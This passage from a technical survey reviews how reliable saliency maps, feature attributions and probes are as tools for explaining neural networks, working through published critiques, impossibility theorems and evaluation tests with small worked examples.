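This second criticism applies to the early steps of the cascade. It is weaker at the last step, where guided backpropagation's maps still looked the same even though every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a map, but that the size of the change should not be used to rank methods. Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient in their own tests, which blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction fell.

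Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. With the noise reduced, gradient maps changed less than they had seemed to, and the largest gap between methods narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

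The other version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy ξ of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values:

score = (ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

The entropy version of the test assumes that a network with random weights should give a more disordered map. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. This test may also be biased, since a map that is already noisy has less room to become more disordered. It sometimes ranked random scores above real methods, though by small margins. Hedström and colleagues checked how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version scored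 between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement.

### Which conclusions survive

None of these critics disputes that a map which ignores the weights cannot explain what a network learned. The warning against judging maps by eye also still holds, and the dispute over integrated gradients strengthens it, because the choice of colours alone made a method that depends on the weights look as if it did not.

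Conclusions about particular methods have held up less well. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and the maps from all ten changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so on a strict yes-or-no test every method passed. Guided backpropagation's maps depend on the weights, but for ordinary images the dependence is so weak that the maps are a poor tool for finding out what a network has learned. The ranking of methods by how much their maps change is unreliable because it reverses under a different measure of change.

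*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a method scores each of the example network's inputs by adding up the weights from that input to the hidden layer. The scores are (1, 1, 1). They change whenever those weights change, so the method would pass a test that randomised the whole network. Yet it gives x3 the same score as x1, even though x3 has no effect on the output.

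### Maps that change while predictions do not

The randomisation tests check for maps that stay the same when they should change, but the opposite failure also occurs. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same images shifted to values from −1 to 0, adjusting only the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical predictions and identical gradient maps, but their maps differed under gradient times input and under integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

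We can do the same to the example network by subtracting 1 from every input and changing the first hidden unit to h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.5) and the second to h2 = x3 + 1. The input (1, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, −1), but the output is still 1 and the gradient is still (2, 2, 0). Gradient times input changes from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 0, 0), and integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives all zeros. If we shift the baseline along with the data, to (−1, −1, −1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) as before. This fix works only if the user knows what the input values represent. Kindermans and colleagues also built a checkerboard-shaped shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps even when the baseline was a black image.

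Small changes to a single image can have a similar effect. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for imperceptible changes that would alter a map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. Even when they nudged each pixel up or down at random by a small fixed amount, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack of the three saliency methods they tested, but they succeeded there too.

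Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing the new map in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its saliency map closely matched the map for a photograph of a cat, while the network's output stayed almost the same. This worked for all six saliency methods they tried.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that such results do not mean the methods are broken. Suppose the example network could take inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.76, 0.75, 0), the sum x1 + x2 is just above the threshold of 1.5, so the output is 0.02 and the gradient is (2, 2, 0). At (0.74, 0.75, 0), the sum is just below the threshold, so the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0, 0). Both maps give the correct local slopes, which change abruptly at the threshold, and a large ReLU network has a great many such thresholds. It would be a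 mistake to read either map as an account of how the network treats images of this kind.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the map. With the curve they recommend, the example network's gradient would be about (1.005, 1.005, 0) at the first point and (0.995, 0.995, 0) at the second. The smoothing restored the original maps of their altered images and made new attacks harder. However, the map then describes a smoothed version of the network, not exactly the one in use.

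Smoothing helps less when the person who wants to mislead controls the network. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that retraining a model can change its explanations arbitrarily. This is possible because real data occupy only a small part of the input space, and a function can keep its values on that part while its slopes in directions leading away from it take any values.

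In the example network, the real data are the eight rows of zeros and ones. Suppose someone adds 2·x1(1 − x1) + 2·x2(1 − x2) + 2·x3(1 − x3) to the output. Each term is zero when its input is 0 or 1, so all eight outputs stay the same. But the gradient at (1, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 2), which is nonzero only for x3, the input that has no effect on the output in any real case. This addition doesn't change the integrated gradients attributions for the real data, computed from a zero baseline, but a different one can. Adding 3·x3·[x1(1 − x1) + x2(1 − x2)] also keeps all eight outputs the same, but it changes the attributions at (1, 1, 1) from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1), which still sum to 1, as completeness requires.

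## Whether a saliency map shows what a model relies on

A saliency map may depend on everything a network has learned and still be a poor guide to how the network would behave if its input changed. People often want to know how it would behave. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would change the decision, or a hospital may ask whether its X-ray classifier would give the same answer without the hospital's tag in the corner of the image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods, including integrated gradients, cannot be relied on to answer such questions.

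### An impossibility theorem

As x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the outputs of the models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both go from 0 to 1. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this change, and x is the only input, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so raising x a little would raise the output of f and lower the output of g. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which will happen.

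The theorem extends this to many inputs and many kinds of question. It makes assumptions about the models, the method and the question.

For any behaviour near the input that the user might ask about, the set of possible models must include models that behave that way there and follow a wide range of piecewise linear functions further out. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition because they compute piecewise linear functions. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

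The method must be complete, and it must be linear at least for models that are a sum of functions of one feature each. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP, a popular method, averages the effect of adding a feature to many subsets of the other features, using baseline data to fill in the missing ones.

The question takes the form of a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with x" and "the output falls with x". Any decision rule is allowed, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right among models that fit the first description, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right among models that fit the second. The theorem states that

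specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A biased coin that ignores the model altogether achieves equality, so no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof works like the example. For any two local behaviours, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models, one with each behaviour, and then change the models' outputs farther from the input until both get the same attribution. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rises" with probability p. The user is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so raising the user's accuracy on one model lowers it equally on the other.

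The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The plain gradient distinguishes f from g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

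### Average cases and trained networks

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, and training might never produce the awkward models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give a result about averages. They consider curves such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

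Suppose the baseline consists of many values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. With a single baseline point close to the input, at 0.87, the signs would agree about 99% of the time. The signs often differ in this example because the attribution compares the input with a distant baseline, as it normally does when people use integrated gradients.

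Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The image results seem less telling, because each feature was a single pixel and few users care about the effect of one pixel. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, since a feature there might be something like an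 applicant's credit history.

The alternative they propose is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, change it at random n times within the range of interest, δ, and see whether the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. If ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting and L is the steepest slope the model can have, then

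sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries would have a 92% chance of detecting a feature that matters. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% would take about 20,000 queries. That is practical for many models, but the method cannot search a whole photograph for unexpected combinations of pixels.

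### Robustness against useful advice

People who use attributions to change a decision also want similar cases to get similar explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no attribution method can be both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point in a direction that would get the user a good enough outcome whenever such an outcome is within reach, and robust if its attributions change continuously with the input.

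The conflict already appears with f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Below x = −0.25 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative, and above x = 0.25 only moving right works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it points in neither direction even though both work. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, which is zero at x = 0.

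Fokkema and colleagues built a checker that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening the background would have made the checker accept it.

Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result does not assume completeness or linearity, but it guarantees a failure only at some inputs, where the best advice switches direction. A method could avoid the failure by returning all the directions that work instead of one. If the inputs with a good outcome form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, pointing to the nearest such input is also both robust and recourse sensitive, but few neural networks are that simple. When robustness and recourse sensitivity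 conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, which seems right for someone who wants a loan.

### Removing what the map marks

Researchers usually test a map on a real network by removing the parts of the input that the map marks as important. In a *deletion* test, they replace the highest-scoring parts first and plot how the network's confidence falls, and a faster fall counts as better. In an *insertion* test, they start from an empty input and restore the highest-scoring parts first, and a faster rise in confidence counts as better.

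Two related measures are common for text. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted probability when the highest-scoring words are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only those words remain. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero.

These tests can miss errors when inputs work together. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), removing x1 alone takes the output from 1 to 0. A map that ranks the inputs x1, x3, x2 therefore gets the same deletion curve as one that ranks them x1, x2, x3, although x3 does nothing. Insertion detects the mistake, because restoring x1 and x3 leaves the output at 0. In a network that computes "x1 or x2", insertion misses the mistake and deletion detects it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that with such an "or", whichever input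 is removed first looks useless, because the other keeps the output from falling. The comprehensiveness of x1 would be zero even if the map correctly marked it.

A more general problem is that an image with many pixels missing is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its confidence may fall for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained network fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there.

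The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) removes the pixels that a saliency map scores highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse on this test than removing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

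Retraining creates another problem, because the test measures a new network rather than the one the map explains. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that relies only on x1 when x2 would have served equally well. A network retrained without x1 learns to use x2 and is just as accurate, so a map that correctly identified x1 fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and remove different fractions of the pixels in the hope of reaching a point where all the copies are gone.

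ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps from several methods before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because a blurred map removes solid patches, which are harder to fill in from their surroundings than scattered pixels. A retrained network was 28% accurate when Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as one random rectangle, but 71% accurate when they removed half of the pixels at random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing a map improved its score. This bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that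 both tended to remove whole objects.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a test greys out exactly the pixels of a bird, the silhouette still shows a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shapes of the removed areas alone carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. It proposes a test called ROAD, which fills each gap with a noisy estimate based on neighbouring pixels, so that the gap is harder to see and the image looks more normal. But blurring still improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons in experiments by Song and colleagues.

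The choice of replacement for removed patches can still change the result of a deletion test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. When they painted the removed patches black, the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better. Removing patches in random order scored 0.355, so the test barely separated the methods from chance. When they instead used attention masking, which excludes the removed patches from the transformer's computation rather than processing them as black, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random order scored 0.512.

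Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a weaker claim, because Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four replacements, and the gap between them was always within the margin of error. Their apparent advantage over chance changed the most. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time, so a better one might give different results. In one malignant case, all the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so a doctor looking at the maps would have had little reason to prefer one to another, even though the methods' deletion scores differed widely.

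### Planting the right answer

Removal tests are indirect because nobody knows what the network relied on. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by building a dataset in which only one known feature predicted the label. They randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label, and then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that scored well on new images must therefore have relied on the alteration, and nearly all of the attribution should fall on the altered region.

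Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 were more than 95% accurate. None of the five methods tested, which included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently put nearly all of the attribution in the right place. SHAP did best, putting 69% of it there, in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would have put 40% there. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the network had responded to its absence. For most methods, the share of attribution in the right place did not rise as a network became more accurate, although the network must have been relying on the alteration more.

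Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which people sometimes read as a map of the important words. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Yet articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention.

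### Cues that nobody was looking for

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, which a hospital checking a classifier for unwanted shortcuts usually does not. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that attributions could reveal a network's reliance on the background of a photograph but could not clearly distinguish correctly labelled training examples from mislabelled ones. Zhou and colleagues dispute part of the evidence. They found that a network they trained on the same images could be accurate using either the animal alone or the background alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct.

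Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues returned to the question in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag that appeared only on the hand X-rays of young children. To confirm the reliance, they added the cue to other images, and the prediction switched to the expected class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal networks, in which adding the cue caused this switch less than 10% of the time. They then scored how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

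| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, network relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, network ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

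The maps marked the tag both when the network relied on it and when it didn't, so a bright tag is weak evidence of reliance. For dog breeds, the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more when the network didn't rely on it. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network for use. Among people who did not know about the false cues, those who saw only a defective network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, so the maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Telling people about the possible cues did not change the median rating with SmoothGrad. The only group to reject a defective network, with a median of 2, knew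 about the cues and used a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two positions are compatible if the maps contain traces of a cue that people fail to notice.

### Attributions inside a language model

Similar doubts arise when researchers attribute an output to features inside a network instead of to its input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They trained a probe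 to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

For a probe with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and did not significantly predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. Methods also often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

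Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, a feature whose activation had changed outranked one whose activation had not about 79% of the time. The figure fell to 52%, little better than chance, when they deleted the word that carried the sentiment. Zhou and colleagues had similar trouble with absent watermarks.

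The main comparison is mismatched, however, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's own output. An attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 does not use the features the way the probe does. The results are a good reason not to treat such scores as causal effects on the language model, but they do not show that SHAP misdescribes the probe.

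### Uses that the evidence supports

Gradients still measure local sensitivity, and integrated gradients still divide the difference in output from a baseline among the input features, provided the user can justify the baseline. But neither method reliably predicts the effect of larger changes to the input without further testing.

A saliency map can also suggest what to test. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag to make maps of images that contain the tag, for the class associated with it. If the map highlights the tag, the next step is to erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes. Erasing the tag settles whether the classifier relies on it, and someone who already suspects the tag can do this without a map. The map is most useful when it draws attention to a tag that nobody had considered, and checking a false alarm takes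 only a few extra runs of the network. A dark region is much less reassuring, because the network may depend on a blur or on the absence of something, which the map does not show.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers who want to use any of these methods on a new task first train a network that is certain to rely on a known cue, and check that the method finds the cue.

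## What a probe measures

A probe learns to predict a property of the input from one layer's activations, while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts the property well on new data, the property is *decodable* from that layer.

Let h be the list of activations that a layer takes on some input, and y the label to predict. A linear probe gives each possible label a probability:

p(y | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

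W contains one weight for every pairing of a label with an activation, and b contains one bias per label. A nonlinear probe has at least one layer of ReLU units of its own:

p(y | h) = softmax(W₂·ReLU(W₁·h))

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations encode which continent a country is in. The researcher picks a layer, say the twelfth, and runs the model on many sentences that name a country. They save the activations at the position of the country's name and label them with its continent. They train W and b on some of this data and measure how often the probe is right on the rest. Africa has 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations, so a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "Africa" would be right for 28% of those countries.

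If France appears in both the training and test data, the probe can memorise that activations for "France" go with "Europe". If the researcher instead sets aside whole countries for testing, the probe can succeed only if the activations for countries on the same continent have something in common.

In the example network, a linear probe on the hidden units h1 and h2 predicts x3 perfectly, because h2 equals x3, even though x3 never affects the output. No probe can do as well for x1, which does affect the output. When h1 is 0.5, x1 must be 1. In the other six rows of the table, h1 is 0, and x1 is 0 in four of them and 1 in two, so the best possible probe is right in six of the eight rows.

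*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) credits three groups with independently starting to probe the inner layers of deep networks in 2016. One of them, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a linear probe at each of 16 points along ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a photograph. The error rate fell at almost every step, from 94% at the first point to 31% at the last. ResNet-50's training objective required the classes to be easy to separate only at the last layer, yet they became easier to separate throughout the network.

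Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) was an early success with language. Linguists draw a sentence's grammar as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cats barked", one link joins "dog" to "barked", while "cats" is three links from "barked" even though it comes right before it. The structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B·(h_i − h_j) approximates the number of links between words i and j. The learned distances closely matched those in the trees. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments with specially built sentences, which confirm that the activations of the language model BERT carry some syntax. In these experiments, it was also hard to separate syntax from meaning, or from how close together two words are.

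### Did the probe learn the task itself?

If the activations preserve all the information in the input sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople instead of thermometers, because the result depends on the probe's ability to learn as well as on the activations.

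"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *control tasks* to measure a probe's own ability to learn a task. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

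They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions. Its first layer gave these results:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one can also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its extra tenth of a point is poor evidence of anything in ELMo that the linear probe missed. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a nonlinear probe got 92.3% right on the real version and 93.0% on the random one. Shrinking the hidden layer made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain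 a probe, but it mostly did not make probes more selective.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that the probe uses this.

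The same figures show that a control task's score depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is a weakness of the method. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with the first layer, 65.2% with the second, and 75.7% with an untrained network. Each word's control tag is random but fixed, so a probe can learn it from activations that encode the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective one tested, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way.

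*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to penalising memorisation at all, because learning a language involves a great deal of it. This is a fair point about language, but a researcher who wants to know what the network learned still has to find out how much the probe memorised.

Researchers still use selectivity and adapt it to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will rescue the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

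In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked selectivity for 12 concepts, such as part of speech, during the training of two language models. They also measured how sensitive the training loss was to changes along the directions each probe used. For 11 of the concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, this sensitivity reached its first peak before selectivity rose fastest. A jump in a probe's score therefore need not mark when a network starts to learn a concept.

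### Measuring the effort

Two probes may reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more data or far more units. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1.

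Bob does not start with a trained probe, however. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total is

code length = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels)

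where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the task from a few examples gives a short code. One that has to see most of the data first gives a long code, however accurate it is in the end.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on parts of speech with a nonlinear probe. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context.

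| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real, control | Code length in kilobits: real, control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7%, 96.3% | 173, 302 |
| 1 | 97.5%, 91.9% | 96, 515 |
| 2 | 97.3%, 89.4% | 115, 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

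In a second code, Alice sends the probe itself, so she has a reason to remove units it doesn't need. The probe for layer 1 of the network started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. These shrank to 55 and 35 units on the real task, but only to 272 and 260 on the control task.

Code length also helps when researchers probe an *untrained* network as a check. Even random layers can help a probe. Alain and Bengio found that those of an untrained network for handwritten digits cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and made every layer above them random. At layer 1, accuracy on parts of speech was only slightly higher for the trained network than for the random one, 97.8% against 95.7%, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. When the probe identified phrase types, the code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. The random network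 still did better than the embeddings alone, because even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words.

The separation was not perfect. At layer 2, on the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the second code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8 kilobits). Code length still depends on the kind of probe that Alice and Bob agree to use.

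### Can activations contain more than the input?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that the worry about probes learning the task rests on a confusion. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activations R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information R carries about T. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on this information, and the best probe gives the closest bound. A researcher who wants to know how much information is present should therefore use the most powerful probe available. On this view, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the activations containing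 the information.

But then the answer is known in advance. The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem stating that no computation on a sentence S can add information about T:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

In the example network, if all eight rows are equally likely, the input contains one bit of information about x1 and the hidden layer contains 0.31 bits. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so its activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but not about the network.

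Their experiments, though, show why this account is incomplete. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context, in eleven languages. In principle, one could work out from BERT's activations which word was present and look up its fastText numbers, so BERT's activations cannot contain less information. Yet their estimates of part-of-speech information were higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 4.2% lower than for fastText. They attribute this to limited training data, which left some of the information in BERT too hard for their probes to extract.

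Alain and Bengio had already answered the theoretical argument by pointing out that a network can make information about its input easier to use, even though it cannot add any. Their example was a picture of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file contain at least as much information as the image on a screen, but a person would recognize the lion quickly only from the screen.

"Exclusive or" is a simple example. Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has hidden units a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The inputs and the hidden layer both determine whether exactly one input is 1, so both contain one bit about it. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly from the inputs. It can classify all four from the hidden layer, because a − 2b is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A large nonlinear probe would score 100% on both, so its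 accuracy would not show that the hidden layer has made this information linearly decodable.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a better target, and they urge others to define it more rigorously. Any such definition has to specify the type of probe. Linear probes are a natural choice because each unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so a single later unit could pick up any property that a linear probe can decode.

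### The Othello board

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves such as "A4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93% before.

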